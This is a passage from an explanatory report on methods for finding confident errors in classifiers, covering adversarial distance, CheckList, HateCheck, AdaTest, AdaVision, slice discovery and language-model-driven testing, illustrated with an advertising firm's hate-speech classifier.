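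To choose the next input, the search multiplies the estimated chance of an error there by how much that error would add. The estimated chance starts as 1 − c. Once the oracle has confirmed at least one error and one correct label, the search estimates it with a logistic regression, a simple model that converts a weighted sum of the input's features and score into a probability. The search refits this model after every answer.

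The table shows the effect on three invented pages, leaving out the distance term.

| Page | Score | Estimated chance of an error | Reward | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A page just above the threshold | 0.66 | 0.34 | 1.08 | 0.37 |
| A family-history page, at the start | 0.95 | 0.05 | 3.00 | 0.15 |
| The same page, after errors on similar pages | 0.95 | 0.30 | 3.00 | 0.90 |

When the search has only the scores to go on, its rewards favour pages near the threshold, much as in a low-confidence search. The rewards can favour confident predictions only after the search has learned where errors are more common than the scores imply. This fits a weakness that Maurer and Bennette acknowledge in the published version of their paper, that the method learns slowly when the budget is small.

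They compared it with the bandit, the coverage search and the low-confidence search in the re-run described earlier. On the cat and dog photographs, its median ratio was 1.2 times that of the coverage search and 1.6 times that of the bandit and the low-confidence search. It also typically did best on the Amazon reviews, but it had no clear lead on the film sentences.

Maurer and Bennette attribute the difference to where each classifier was overconfident. The film-sentence classifier was overconfident mostly at scores just above 0.65, where a low-confidence search looks anyway. The review classifier was most overconfident at around 0.9. The explanation is plausible, and it favours the new method somewhat, since a firm doesn't know in advance which kind of classifier it has. But their claim of consistently superior performance rests on two of the four datasets. They also didn't include random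 checks, so we can't tell from the comparison whether the bandit did better than chance.

### Adversarial distance

Bennette and colleagues took a different approach in 2020. They looked for predictions that change too easily. Their method has four steps:

1. For every image in the pool, a program finds an altered version that the classifier labels differently. It starts from a version so distorted that the label has already changed, then moves back towards the original in small random steps for as long as the label stays changed.
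2. The program measures the average change per pixel between the original and the altered image.
3. It fits a smooth curve to these measurements, which gives the typical change needed at each confidence score.
4. It subtracts the typical change from the actual one. The result is the image's adversarial distance, and the oracle checks the images with the lowest values first.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that photographs with a score of 0.95 typically need an average change of 0.020 per pixel before the label flips, and the label of one of them flips after 0.008. Its adversarial distance is 0.008 − 0.020 = −0.012, so it ranks near the top of the list. A photograph with a score of 0.7 whose label flips after the same 0.008 might be ordinary for its score and rank much lower.

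The reasoning is that such a prediction may depend on a feature that happened to occur with the class in the training data. Bennette and colleagues show a photograph of a dog that a classifier had labelled "cat", seemingly because of a light-coloured hand in the picture. After a small alteration, the classifier relied on the dog's dark nose and gave the right label. The original photograph already contained the evidence for "dog", so a small change was enough to correct the label.

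They tested the method in the experiment on pets, faces and footwear described earlier. Before the search, they recalibrated each classifier by rescaling its scores on separate data, which made crude miscalibration a less likely cause of any excess errors. Adversarial distance had the highest average ratio on all three datasets. On the cats and dogs, where the recalibrated classifier was only slightly overconfident, its ratio was about 4 after 20 checks and still above 2 after 50. The first errors it found were dogs with light fur or on light backgrounds, which fits a training set with no black cats.

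The ratio covers all checks so far, so its drop from 4 to just over 2 understates how far the error rate fell in the later checks. If the average score of the checked images stayed the same and the final ratio was 2.2, the last 30 checks found errors only at the rate the scores predicted. The method can't use the oracle's answers to choose later checks, because it fixes the order of the list before the first one.

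The most convincing part of the experiment is the comparison with random sampling. Adversarial distance picked photographs with about the same confidence scores as random sampling did, but more of them were errors. Its advantage therefore can't come from picking photographs with lower scores, as the coverage search did.

In 2021, Bennette and colleagues extended the method to data other than images. They trained a neural network to imitate the classifier's scores, then used the copy to find which direction to move an input to change the real classifier's label. They tested this on film sentences, recordings of speech sounds (phonemes) and measurements of yeast, with 100 runs of 50 checks from pools of 250. Adversarial distance again had the highest ratio on all three, though it didn't always find the most errors. Its ratio was about 1 on the film sentences, where the classifier had little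 or no overconfidence, and about 2 on the phonemes.

The advertising firm would have some trouble using the 2021 method because it needs numerical inputs. Bennette and colleagues reduced each film sentence to ten numbers before the test, and a small change to those numbers might not correspond to any sentence a person could write. The imitation was also least accurate on the film sentences, and they expect its accuracy to fall as the number of features grows. Either a poor imitation or a well-calibrated classifier could therefore explain the modest result on those sentences.

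### How did the older methods compare with random checks?

Bennette and colleagues also included the bandit, the coverage search and random checks in their two sets of experiments. The table gives approximate average ratios.

| Dataset | Random checks | Bandit and coverage search | Facility-location search | Adversarial distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cats and dogs | 1 | 1 | Not tested | 4, falling to just over 2 |
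| Footwear | 1 | 1 | Not tested | Highest |
| Faces | Nearly 2 | Nearly 2 | Not tested | Highest |
| Film sentences | Below 1 | Below 1 | Below 1 | 1 |
| Phonemes | 1 or slightly more | 1 or slightly more | 2, after a slow start | 2 |
| Yeast | Above 1 | Above 1 | Above 1 | Highest |

The faces show why a ratio above 1 isn't enough. Bennette and colleagues trained that classifier on colour photographs and tested it on grey ones, which made it overconfident almost everywhere. Random checks then found nearly twice as many errors as the scores predicted, and the older searches did no better. (The paper's discussion names footwear as the exception instead, but its results section and the large drop in accuracy both point to the faces.)

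Facility-location search did worse here than in its own paper. On the phoneme data, it was usually slow to find a first error, but its model then quickly learned the pattern. Bennette and colleagues suggest starting with adversarial distance, then giving the errors it finds to facility-location search. That makes sense, since adversarial distance finds errors early but doesn't learn from them.

These results conflict with the original test by Lakkaraju and colleagues, in which the bandit beat both random checks and the low-confidence search. The bandit could have beaten random checks just by favoring regions with low scores, but that less easily explains why it beat the low-confidence search. If scores are calibrated, checking the lowest first finds the most errors that can be expected from scores alone, so a search that does better must be using other information.

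The main results, however, came from decision trees. A tree gives every input in a leaf the same score, so the low-confidence search had few distinct scores to sort by, and tree scores are often badly calibrated. The bandit also had better features for the photographs in that test than the compressed pixels used in the later tests. It may be valuable when the features are good, but the later tests show no sign of this with ordinary features. Adversarial distance had an advantage over the bandit because it could request many extra predictions on altered inputs, while the bandit received only one prediction per input.

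More recent search methods mostly have other goals. Nguyen and Nguyen (2023), in *Efficient Failure Pattern Identification of Predictive Algorithms*, look for groups of at least M similar errors, where the user chooses M, and treat isolated errors as noise. They report that standard active-learning methods do poorly at this task. *Discovering Knowledge Deficiencies of Language Models on Massive Knowledge Base* aims to maximize the error rate its search finds in a language model within a budget, without adjusting for the model's confidence. It rephrases each question several times so that an unlucky wording doesn't count as a gap in knowledge.

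*ProEval* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses other models' results on the same questions, which none of the older searches had. If earlier models tended to fail two questions together, a failure on one raises the estimated chance of failure on the other. The search favours questions whose estimated chance of failure is high or very uncertain. The paper reports failure rates about 2 to 5 times those of other methods that use a language model to generate test questions.

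Their evidence that failures go together is weaker than it looks, because it comes from only five models. If each answer is either right or wrong, five models can produce only 30 patterns in which some succeed and some fail, and many questions will therefore share a pattern by chance. The failure rates also don't resolve Maurer and Bennette's objection, because a question that other models get wrong may be one on which the tested model already reports low confidence.

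### Are expected errors still worth finding?

Bansal and Weld's paper predates this objection but contains the start of a reply. They say that wrong assignments to the critical class are harmful and that a search must discover them. They add that the right way to score a search depends on what its user wants to do with the errors. A hateful page does the same damage to a client even if the classifier's confidence score already implied some chance of error.

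Whether the firm should pay to find that page depends on the costs. Suppose reading a page costs $0.10 and leaving a hateful page labelled benign costs $5. If the classifier is calibrated, a page with score c is worth reading when (1 − c) × $5 is more than $0.10, or when c is below 0.98. At a score of 0.99, the classifier makes one error per 100 pages on average, so finding one costs $10 in reading and saves $5. The firm is better off leaving these errors alone, as Maurer and Bennette's argument implies.

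This calculation is wrong when the classifier is overconfident. If 10% of the family-history pages with a score of 0.99 are hateful, each unread page costs the firm $0.50 on average, ten times what the score implies. The firm should read them all, but it couldn't tell that from the scores. Discovering overconfidence like this can change how the firm handles thousands of pages, whereas finding an expected error usually fixes only one.

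The calculation changes again if some errors are much worse than others. A direct threat against a named person might cost the firm $2,000 if it appeared beside a client's advertisement. Pages that could contain such a threat would be worth reading even at a score of 0.999, where the expected loss is $2 per page. A search that put these pages first could be well worth its cost even if its discovery ratio were only 1, because the ratio counts every error equally.

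## What can hand-written test templates reveal about a language classifier?

A firm can avoid much of the cost of labelling by writing the inputs itself, since anyone who writes "I didn't love the food" knows that the sentence is negative. Filling in the blanks of a single sentence pattern can produce hundreds of inputs. In 2019 and 2020, researchers tried such patterns on commercial sentiment classifiers and found simple kinds of negation that the classifiers got wrong at least 90% of the time. Models from 2026 do far better on tests from those years but still fail in some consistent ways. Because the tester wrote the sentences, the failure rates are a poor guide to how often a classifier fails on the firm's pages.

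### A grid of abilities and tests

*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduced CheckList, a method and a program for behavioural testing. A behavioural test pairs an input, or a set of related inputs, with the behaviour expected of a correct model. The idea comes from software engineering, where testers often check what a program does without looking at its code.

The tester fills in a grid. Each row is a capability that the task requires. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest ten to start with, including vocabulary, names, negation, typing errors, the order of events, and who did what to whom. Each column is a kind of test:

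| Kind of test | What the tester writes | Example for a sentiment classifier | The classifier fails if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum functionality | Simple inputs with a known label | "The food is not poor" | It returns "negative" |
| Invariance | A change that shouldn't matter | Replacing "Cuba" with "Canada" in a tweet | The label changes and its probability moves by more than 0.1 |
| Directional expectation | A change with a known effect | Adding "You are lame" to a tweet to an airline | The sentiment score rises by more than 0.1 |

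An invariance test needs no labels because it compares two predictions. If a classifier classifies a tweet about Cuba as positive and the same tweet about Canada as negative, at least one prediction is wrong, whatever the tweet's true sentiment. The tester decides once that changing the country should not affect the sentiment, and a program can then make that change in any number of unlabelled tweets. Directional tests don't need labels either. The advertising firm could add "Dwarves are vermin" to 10,000 unlabelled pages and expect the classifier to mark every one as hateful.

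A directional test can also fail when every label is right. If adding "You are lame" to a rude tweet raises its positive score from 0.05 to 0.20, the tweet is still labelled negative. This is odd behaviour, but the firm wouldn't count it as an error.

### From slots to a failure rate

Ribeiro and colleagues' main example is the template "I {negation} {positive verb} the {thing}". Suppose a tester lists four negations, five verbs (such as "love" and "recommend") and 15 things that an airline passenger might have an opinion about. A program combines every choice with every other, which gives 4 × 5 × 15 = 300 sentences. Some of them, such as "I wouldn't say I love the food", are mild enough to pass as neutral, so she counts a failure only when the classifier returns "positive". With invented results, the test might come out like this:

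| Negation | Sentences | Labelled positive |
|---|---|---|
| didn't | 75 | 3 |
| don't | 75 | 6 |
| wouldn't say I | 75 | 36 |
| can't say I | 75 | 75 |
| Total | 300 | 120 |

The failure rate is 120/300 = 40%. If the tester hadn't thought of "can't say I", the rate for the same classifier would have been 45/225 = 20%. If she had listed 150 things instead of 15, she would have tested 3,000 sentences and probably found the same two weaknesses. The breakdown by negation is therefore more useful than the total.

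To estimate how many errors a weakness causes in use, the firm also needs to know how common such sentences are. If one review in 2,000 contains "can't say I" followed by a positive verb, getting all of them wrong lowers a classifier's accuracy by 0.05 percentage points.

CheckList's program helps testers build the word lists for their templates. A tester can type "I really ___ the flight", and a language model suggests words for the blank, such as "enjoyed", "loved" and "regret". The tester then sorts them into positive and negative. Google's classifier failed on 76.4% of the sentences that Ribeiro and colleagues generated from the negation template.

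### Commercial classifiers in 2019 and 2020

Ribeiro and colleagues tested the sentiment classifiers that Microsoft, Google and Amazon were selling in November 2019, and got similar results when they repeated the tests the following April. They also tested research models, including RoBERTa, which they had trained on film reviews. The table shows some of the failure rates.

| Test | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | RoBERTa |
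|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The food is not poor" | 18.8% | 54.2% | 29.4% | 2.6% |
| "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't" | 100% | 90.4% | 100% | 7.2% |
| "I used to hate this airline, although now I like it" | 41.0% | 36.6% | 42.2% | 11.0% |
| Changing a place name | 7.0% | 20.8% | 14.8% | 6.4% |
| Adding a random web address or user name | 9.6% | 13.4% | 24.8% | 7.4% |
| Adding a negative phrase | 0.8% | 34.6% | 5.0% | 13.2% |

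These figures make the classifiers look worse than they were overall, because Ribeiro and colleagues published the tests with high failure rates. A failure rate can also reflect a mismatch between the model and the test. RoBERTa misclassified 81.8% of plainly neutral sentences, such as "That is a private aircraft", because its training data had only positive and negative labels.

The research models' results on templates can also differ widely from their results on ordinary text. About 18% of the film-review test sentences contained a negation, and RoBERTa classified 93.9% of these correctly, while BERT, an older model, classified 91.5% correctly. But on template sentences like "I wouldn't say, given it's a Tuesday, that this pilot was great", RoBERTa failed 30.2% of the time and BERT 74.0%. Real reviews probably contain other clues to the writer's opinion, so a model can often classify them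 correctly without handling the negation. The template exposes this weakness by removing those clues, but that also makes it a poor measure of how often the weakness causes errors in real reviews.

### Do the grid and the templates help testers?

In one of two user studies, Ribeiro and colleagues spent about five hours with the team responsible for Microsoft's classifier. The team already had years of customer complaints and its own tests for negation and emojis. They thought of about 30 new tests, had time to run about 20, and found many bugs they hadn't known about, though the paper doesn't give a number. Some of their ideas were new to the researchers, such as testing hashtags like "#IHateYou" and implied negation like "I wish it was good". There was no comparison group, and the researchers helped with the programming, so the session is mainly evidence that a well-tested product can still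 have simple faults.

The other study was a controlled experiment in which eighteen people had two hours to test a BERT model that decides whether two questions mean the same thing. All had experience with language software; eight came from industry and ten from universities. They worked in three groups of six and wrote only minimum functionality tests. The table gives the average per person.

| | No guidance | List of capabilities | List and template tool |
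|---|---|---|---|
| Tests written | 5.8 | 10.2 | 13.5 |
| Cases per test | 7.3 | 5.0 | 198 |
| Capabilities tested | 3.2 | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| Bugs worth fixing | 2.2 | 5.5 | 6.2 |

Most of the additional bugs testers found came from using the list of capabilities, a set of short descriptions. The template tool multiplied the number of test cases by about 40 but added less than one bug per person, which is well within the spread between participants. The testers judged which of their own bugs were worth fixing, but a person who had written none of the tests later rated the bugs and reached nearly the same totals.

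A list of capabilities prompts a tester who has finished with spelling to try negation or word order, whereas the rules in Vandenhof and Law's method kept each worker on one topic. But the tester will still miss anything that neither she nor the people who wrote the list thought of.

### HateCheck

The advertising firm would get more direct use from *HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020), a set of tests for hate-speech classifiers. To avoid relying on their own imagination, Röttger and colleagues interviewed 21 employees of 16 British, German and American organisations that deal with online hate. Several interviewees complained that classifiers flag people who quote abuse in order to condemn it, so *HateCheck* tests for this mistake. The researchers listed 59 abilities based on the interviews and earlier research, then kept 29 that they could test with short English texts and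 undisputed labels. They left out humour, for example, because people disagree about when a joke is hateful.

Eighteen of the tests contain hateful texts. The other 11 contain harmless texts that resemble hateful ones, as "I love immigrants" resembles "I hate immigrants". Röttger and colleagues wrote 3,901 cases, mostly from templates, and had five trained annotators check each one. For 22 cases, fewer than four annotators agreed with the intended label. The researchers removed these and every other case from the same templates, which left 3,728.

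They then tested two BERT models and two commercial products, Google's Perspective and Two Hat's SiftNinja, in December 2020 and January 2021. The table shows the share of cases that one of the BERT models and each of the two products labelled correctly.

| Test | BERT | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct threats | 87.2% | 100% | 4.5% |
| Hate with spaces between the letters | 43.9% | 74.0% | 22.5% |
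| Harmless negation ("No Muslim deserves to die") | 12.8% | 3.8% | 96.2% |
| Quoting hate to condemn it | 26.6% | 15.6% | 79.8% |
| All hateful cases | 75.5% | 89.5% | 9.0% |
| All harmless cases | 36.0% | 48.2% | 86.6% |

SiftNinja would have been nearly useless to the firm, since it labelled 91% of the hateful cases as harmless. Perspective's main fault was false alarms, a much less serious problem for the firm. The overall accuracies don't show this difference, and they depend on the mix of cases the researchers happened to write. Hateful texts make up 68.8% of the suite, so a program that called everything hateful would be more accurate than this BERT model, which scored 63.2%.

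Röttger and colleagues warn that doing well on a test shows only that a classifier lacks one particular weakness. HateCheck covers seven target groups, including women, Muslims and immigrants, so a classifier could pass every case and still miss abuse of other groups, such as dwarves or data miners.

### How do models of 2025 and 2026 do?

Current language models pass most of HateCheck. The four that Wang and Song tested in September 2026 had a balanced accuracy of at least 0.953, while Perspective's results from 2020 work out at 0.69. On texts that quote hate to condemn it, MiniMax M3.1 Flash was right 84.4% of the time and Perspective 15.6%. But *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025) reports that Llama-3, Mistral and Flan-T5 got between 77% and 94% of these texts wrong. The HateCheck cases have also been public for more than five years, so newer models may have been trained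 on them.

Wang and Song used HateCheck's templates for an invariance test, comparing each model's answers across groups on the 421 templates that have the same wording for all seven. Hy4 Preview missed hateful statements about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same statements about other groups, and DeepSeek Flash missed them 4.4 points more often. In 30 templates, Hy4 missed the version about women but few or no other versions. In 22 of those, its stated reason was that the abuse was personal dislike or did not target a group.

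When the same words were about another group, the reason it gave typically cited that group's protected status. One of the BERT models in 2020 had the same bias, but far worse. It was 34.9% accurate on cases about women and about 71% accurate on the rest.

Wang and Song then added HateCheck's definition of hate speech, which lists sex as a protected characteristic, to the instructions. Hy4's gap for women fell only to 6.7 points, a change small enough to be due to chance. Its gap for immigrants grew from 2.9 to 6.7 points, because the definition mentions national origin but not immigrants. A firm that checked only overall accuracy could easily miss this side effect.

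Other researchers have carried HateCheck into new languages. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) covers ten, and *SEAHateCheck* (Ng, Kumaresan and colleagues, 2026) adds Indonesian, Tagalog, Thai and Vietnamese. Ng and colleagues had native speakers check 16,415 cases and kept the 83% on which all three annotators agreed and raised no objection. Models found slang the hardest. (The paper names Tagalog as the weakest language in its abstract and singles out Vietnamese in its introduction.)

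Language models still have trouble with negation in question answering. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) took questions that a model had answered correctly and inserted a negation, as in "What is not the capital of Spain?" GPT-5.6 Luna repeated its original answer in 52% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in about 40%. People rarely ask such questions, so these rates are weak evidence about everyday use, and the task isn't classification. But the six open models tested were more likely to repeat their original answer when they had been more confident in it.

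### False alarms in tests without labels

Invariance and directional tests depend on the tester correctly judging how a change to the input should affect the output. *Test It Before You Trust It* (Racharak, Ragkhitwetsagul and colleagues, 2025) describes a negation test that changes "common" to "not uncommon" in a question about penguins in Miami and requires the answer to reverse. But "not uncommon" means fairly common, so a model that correctly keeps its answer fails the test.

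This happens often enough to distort the results. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025) applied 36 rules of this kind to GPT-4, Llama 3 and Hermes 2, and found an average failure rate of 18%. Rates for individual rules ranged from 0% to 80%. The researchers checked 937 of the failures by hand, and about 62% were real, according to *From Untestable to Testable* (2026). If that share held throughout, the true failure rate would be about 11%. *LLMORPH* (2026), which describes the software, reports false-alarm rates of 0% to 70%, depending on the rule and the task. A firm should therefore have someone read a sample of each rule's failures before acting on its failure rate.

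### Counting only confident errors

Published results from these suites usually give a failure rate or an accuracy without separating confident errors from known unknowns. The firm can separate them if it saves the confidence score with every prediction. The code for *CheckList* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) lets the tester write her own rule for what counts as a pass, based on the confidence as well as the label. The program leaves a case out of the count if the rule returns "None", so a rule that returns "None" for every score of 0.9 or less restricts the test to confident predictions.

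In the invented negation test, suppose that 200 of the 300 predictions score above 0.9 and that 90 of these are wrong. The failure rate among confident predictions is 90/200 = 45%, and confident errors make up 90/300 = 30% of all the sentences. Both figures are legitimate, but a tester has to state which one she is using. Scores above 0.9 imply at most 20 errors among the 200 predictions, so the standardized discovery ratio is at least 90/20 = 4.5, though only for sentences of this kind.

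For an invariance test, the rule should keep only pairs in which both predictions have confidence above the threshold. If the predicted labels differ and the change doesn't affect the correct label, one of the two must be a confident error. A reviewer has to read only those pairs to find out which.

Some classifiers need a different cut-off. Perspective returns a percentage for hatefulness, which Röttger and colleagues converted to a label using a 50% cut-off. If the firm reads this percentage as a probability and sets its confidence threshold at 0.9, it would count only the hateful cases that score below 10%, because those are the confident "benign" labels. SiftNinja returned only four grades, from no hate to severe, which are too coarse for a threshold.

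A tester can ask a language model for its confidence along with each label, as Wang and Song did. They found that the models' errors about women were, on average, no less confident than their errors about other groups, so sending low-confidence answers to a reviewer would not close the gap between groups. Swapping the group named in a template revealed that gap without using the confidence scores.

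## What does a language model add to a human tester?

Anyone who writes test templates has to think of a weakness before testing for it. A language model can suggest weaknesses as well as test sentences, and it writes the sentences much faster than a person can. *Adaptive Testing and Debugging of NLP Models* (Ribeiro and Lundberg, 2022) introduced AdaTest, a tool that uses a language model this way. Experts found about five times as many failures per minute with AdaTest as with CheckList's templates. The experts still decided which failures were real. In some newer systems a language model makes that decision too, which saves human work but can miss any error that the language model shares with the classifier being tested.

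### The testing loop

AdaTest works with behavioural tests, for example that a sentiment classifier should not label "I am a racial minority" negative. The program gives each test a failure score, such as the probability that the classifier assigns to the forbidden label. It then repeats these steps:

1. The program picks about seven tests from one topic, favouring high failure scores but keeping some variety. It puts them in a prompt for GPT-3, a language model from 2020, with the highest scores near the end, where they influence the output most.
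2. GPT-3 writes 25 to 150 similar tests.
3. The program runs them through the classifier and sorts them by failure score.
4. The user reads the top few, keeps the valid ones and groups them into topics. The next prompt draws on these.

One user accepted four suggestions in turn, all negative sentences. The classifier's confidence in "positive" was 0 for the first, "This is not good". It rose to 0.28 for a complaint about pizza, 0.60 for one about snails, and 0.94 for the last, "I didn't think the eggs were very good".

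The search began with a sentence that the classifier labeled correctly and ended with an error whose confidence was above the advertising firm's threshold of 0.9. Sorting by failure score puts confident errors at the top of the list, so the method suits the firm. If its tester asked for hateful sentences, the failure score would be the probability that the classifier assigns to "benign". However, the published results count all failures, including low-confidence ones.

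The user's judgement keeps bad tests out of the loop. GPT-3 also proposed that "I am tired of being silenced" should not be labelled negative, which is a bad test because the sentence is negative. If the user had kept it, later suggestions would have imitated it.

### How many more failures did people find?

Ribeiro and Lundberg asked ten people with a background in machine learning to test Microsoft's sentiment classifier and GPT-2, an older language model used here to complete sentences. Each person had eight tasks of eight minutes, half with AdaTest and half with CheckList, and began each task with four tests that the model passed. A person did worse with AdaTest in only one of the 80 sessions, finding one fewer failure. The count of failures left out near-duplicates, which is reasonable but excludes most of what templates produce.

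The experts also found failures in topics that looked safe. Microsoft's classifier had failed only 4% of the cases in an earlier template test of clearly positive sentences. The classifier labelled "I really liked this place" correctly, but called "I really like this place" neutral.

A second study is closer to the firm's work. Twenty-four Americans with no technical background, half progressive and half conservative, looked for acceptable political statements that Google's Perspective would classify as toxic. They found about ten times as many per minute with AdaTest as they did by typing their own sentences and watching the predictions change. Everyone used AdaTest second, so practice may explain part of the difference. Ribeiro and Lundberg estimate that practice multiplied the rate by at most 2.5, which would still leave a fourfold gain.

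Some participants wrote statements on behalf of the other political side. Six other people then judged whether they might appropriately post the statements written for their own side. They accepted statements by genuine members of their side twice as often as statements by people playing the role. Testers who know the group concerned are still needed, even with a language model.

### Retraining on the failures

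In AdaTest's second loop, developers retrain the classifier on the failures and then test it again, since a repair often goes too far. One sentiment classifier had wrongly labeled neutral statements about immigration as negative. After it was retrained on those statements, it also labeled "I oppose the Muslim ban" as neutral. The next round of testing revealed this error, and further training corrected it.

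Ribeiro and Lundberg tried the loop on two RoBERTa models, one for sentiment and one for deciding whether two questions mean the same thing. For each model they chose six topics with high failure rates and repeated the loop until new failures became hard to find. This took about three or four rounds and produced 42 to 56 tests per topic on average. For comparison, they retrained the same models on 50 template sentences per topic. The table gives accuracy after training on all six topics.

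| Test data | Before | After template data | After AdaTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate questions, ordinary | 91.9% | 91.0% | 91.1% |
| Duplicate questions, from a harder source | 44.4% | 32.9% | 53.8% |
| Sentiment, ordinary | 76.8% | 76.3% | 75.8% |
| Sentiment, from a harder source | 62.0% | 63.0% | 67.0% |

The retrained models did better on unfamiliar data and slightly worse on ordinary data. Ribeiro and Lundberg also counted how many topics in the CheckList suites moved above or below a 20% failure rate. Training on AdaTest's data fixed the chosen topics and some others, and rarely broke any. Training on template data often broke topics that had been fine, and so did training on AdaTest's data when it stopped after one round. This suggests that the repeated testing mattered more than the variety of the sentences. However, several rounds of testing take more human time than filling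 in a template, so the two methods weren't compared at equal effort.

The best practical evidence comes from a company team whose model picked out tasks in emails and meeting notes. The team had already used GPT-3 to write extra training data. One member then spent about three hours in AdaTest's repair loop, with the same language model. On two new datasets, the F1 score rose to 77.3 and 76.5, compared with 65.6 and 66.0 for the team's earlier data. Both approaches used GPT-3, so the gain came from the way the loop used it.

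### Letting people state their hypothesis

AdaTest suggests tests that resemble earlier ones, but the user can't say how they should be similar. If the firm's tester suspected that the classifier misses abuse phrased as a compliment, she would first have to write some examples. *Supporting Human-AI Collaboration in Auditing LLMs with LLMs* (Rastogi, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023) introduced AdaTest++, a version with a box for requests in ordinary language, where the tester could ask for insulting compliments. It also has five fill-in-the-blank requests, which the researchers based on watching six specialists in algorithmic harm at work. A diagram shows the passes and failures in each topic, and users can mark a result "Not sure".

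Six employees of a technology company tried AdaTest++ for half an hour each. Three looked for bias related to people's identity in Microsoft's sentiment classifier and found an average of 27.6 failures each. The other three tested a question-answering program built on GPT-3 and averaged 19.6 each. AdaTest++'s language model wrote 80% of the failing tests in the first task and 64% in the second.

Participants found about 0.8 failures a minute overall, within the range of 0.6 to 2 reported for the original AdaTest. The earlier studies gave people narrower tasks, and this study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether the new controls helped. It does show where some of the ideas came from, such as a children's maths textbook nearby that prompted one participant to try simple sums on the program.

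Being able to state a hypothesis also made it easier for testers to collect only evidence that supported it. One person requested sentences showing bias against Mormons, but no unbiased sentences about Mormons for comparison. Two others, who suspected that the program was bad at arithmetic, didn't save the sums it got right. A developer who opened their folders would see a long list of failures but couldn't tell how often the program succeeds.

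### Fetching photographs from a description

Language models write test sentences easily, but a tester of image classifiers needs photographs. *Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models* (Gao, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) presents AdaVision, a tool that retrieves them. The user types a description such as "stop sign", and CLIP, a model that measures how well a picture matches a text, fetches matching pictures from a collection of 5 billion. The user marks some of the results as passes, failures or off-topic. The next search combines the description with up to three of the marked pictures, preferably failures, so it returns pictures that resemble earlier errors. GPT-3 suggests further descriptions.

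Forty people used AdaVision and a simpler version that searched by description alone, for 15 to 20 minutes each. They tested three kinds of model, including a large image classifier and Google's object detector. They found nearly twice as many failures with AdaVision, including stop signs partly covered by snow, which the detector missed. Twelve people found at least two separate weaknesses with AdaVision, compared with one person using the simpler version.

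Gao and colleagues then retrained the image classifier on 600 pictures from 30 topics found with AdaVision. Accuracy on new pictures from these topics rose from 72.6% to 91.2%. Retraining on 600 ordinary pictures of the same objects raised it to 82.5%, so about half of the gain was possible without searching for errors. Retraining on the AdaVision pictures left accuracy at 88.4% on ImageNet, the standard collection the classifier was built for. Accuracy on pictures of the same objects from five harder collections rose from 78.0% to 84.0%, compared with 82.1% after retraining on the ordinary pictures.

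### Can an algorithm group the errors instead?

In slice discovery, an algorithm searches a labelled test set for groups of similar inputs on which the model makes many errors. A person then tries to describe in words what the inputs in each group, called a slice, have in common. This needs less human work than AdaVision, but it can only find weaknesses that have examples in the test set.

Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, tested whether slices lead people to the right description. Fifteen computer science students each saw 12 sets of photographs and wrote down where they thought an object detector was weak. The sets came from two algorithms, Domino and PlaneSpot, or were random samples of errors. The researchers then fetched new photographs that matched each description and counted the description as correct if the detector's accuracy on them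 was at least 20 percentage points below its accuracy for that kind of object.

| Source of the photographs | Correct descriptions |
|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% |
| PlaneSpot | 49% |
| Domino | 73% |

Only Domino's advantage over random errors was statistically significant. The researchers could check 136 of the 180 descriptions because the others had too few matching photographs.

Slices that were easy to describe were no more likely to be described correctly. When at least 15 of the 20 photographs in a slice matched a student's description, the description was correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all slices from the two algorithms. For example, suppose a detector misses 20 of 200 trains in snow, the same rate as for other trains. An algorithm looking for errors might return just those 20. The obvious description, "trains in snow", would be wrong because the detector is no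 more likely to miss a train in snow. The three students who saw each slice all agreed on its meaning only 25% of the time.

AdaVision guards against this mistake by showing users new pictures that fit their description, which they can then revise. Gao and colleagues compared its topics with Domino's slices, which a program captioned instead of a person. On new pictures, the image classifier failed 28.5% of the time for AdaVision's topics and 7% to 9% for Domino's. The comparison favours AdaVision somewhat, because the researchers took the five topics with the most failures for each object and ran some of the sessions themselves. But the researchers also had to leave out between a third and three fifths of Domino's captions, such as "a photo of skiing at sandal", because they were so poor.

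### Language models that test without a person

Other systems give nearly the whole job to language models. *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration* (2025) has one model invent tasks for another model, or for itself, and score the answers. When people reviewed tasks invented by GPT-4o, they judged a high proportion valid and mostly agreed with the model's scoring of its own answers.

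ProbeLLM, the search by Huang and colleagues described earlier, looks for new topics by grouping the questions asked so far, showing the generator a typical one from each group, and asking for something different. For Grok 4.1 Fast, it used 34% to 69% of its budget on new topics and the rest on variations on earlier questions, depending on which existing test supplied the first questions.

ProbeLLM also groups the failures and has a language model describe each group. To avoid descriptions that are too broad, it pairs failures at the edge of a group with the most similar questions that the tested model got right. Such contrasts would have helped the students in Johnson and colleagues' study, because a few correctly detected trains in snow would have ruled out the wrong description.

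Automatic graders sometimes do poorly when people check their results. *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models* (Moshood, Bolante and colleagues, 2026) reports that people confirmed only 19 of the 312 failures that automatic classifiers had flagged in two models from 2026.

It is hard to tell from these results whether a language model alone would beat a person who uses one. Ribeiro and Lundberg counted failures per minute of human time, while Huang and colleagues reported the share of questions that a model failed. A fair comparison would give the model alone and the person using a model the same classifier and the same number of queries, and have the same reviewers confirm the errors.

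### What if the models share a blind spot?

A blind spot in the model that writes the tests leaves some tests unwritten. A blind spot in the grader is harder to notice, because the test runs, the classifier fails, and the grader marks the wrong answer as correct. As a hypothetical example with invented numbers, suppose the firm has a language model grade its classifier on 1,000 pages, and the language model and the classifier each mislabel 100 of them.

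| | Errors coincide only by chance | Most errors shared |
|---|---|---|
| Pages that both mislabel | 10 | 80 |
| Real errors flagged | 90 | 20 |
| False alarms | 90 | 20 |

In both cases, half of the flagged pages are real errors. A reviewer who reads only the flagged pages can't tell whether the grader missed 10 errors or 80. To find out, she also has to read a sample of the pages on which the grader and the classifier agree.

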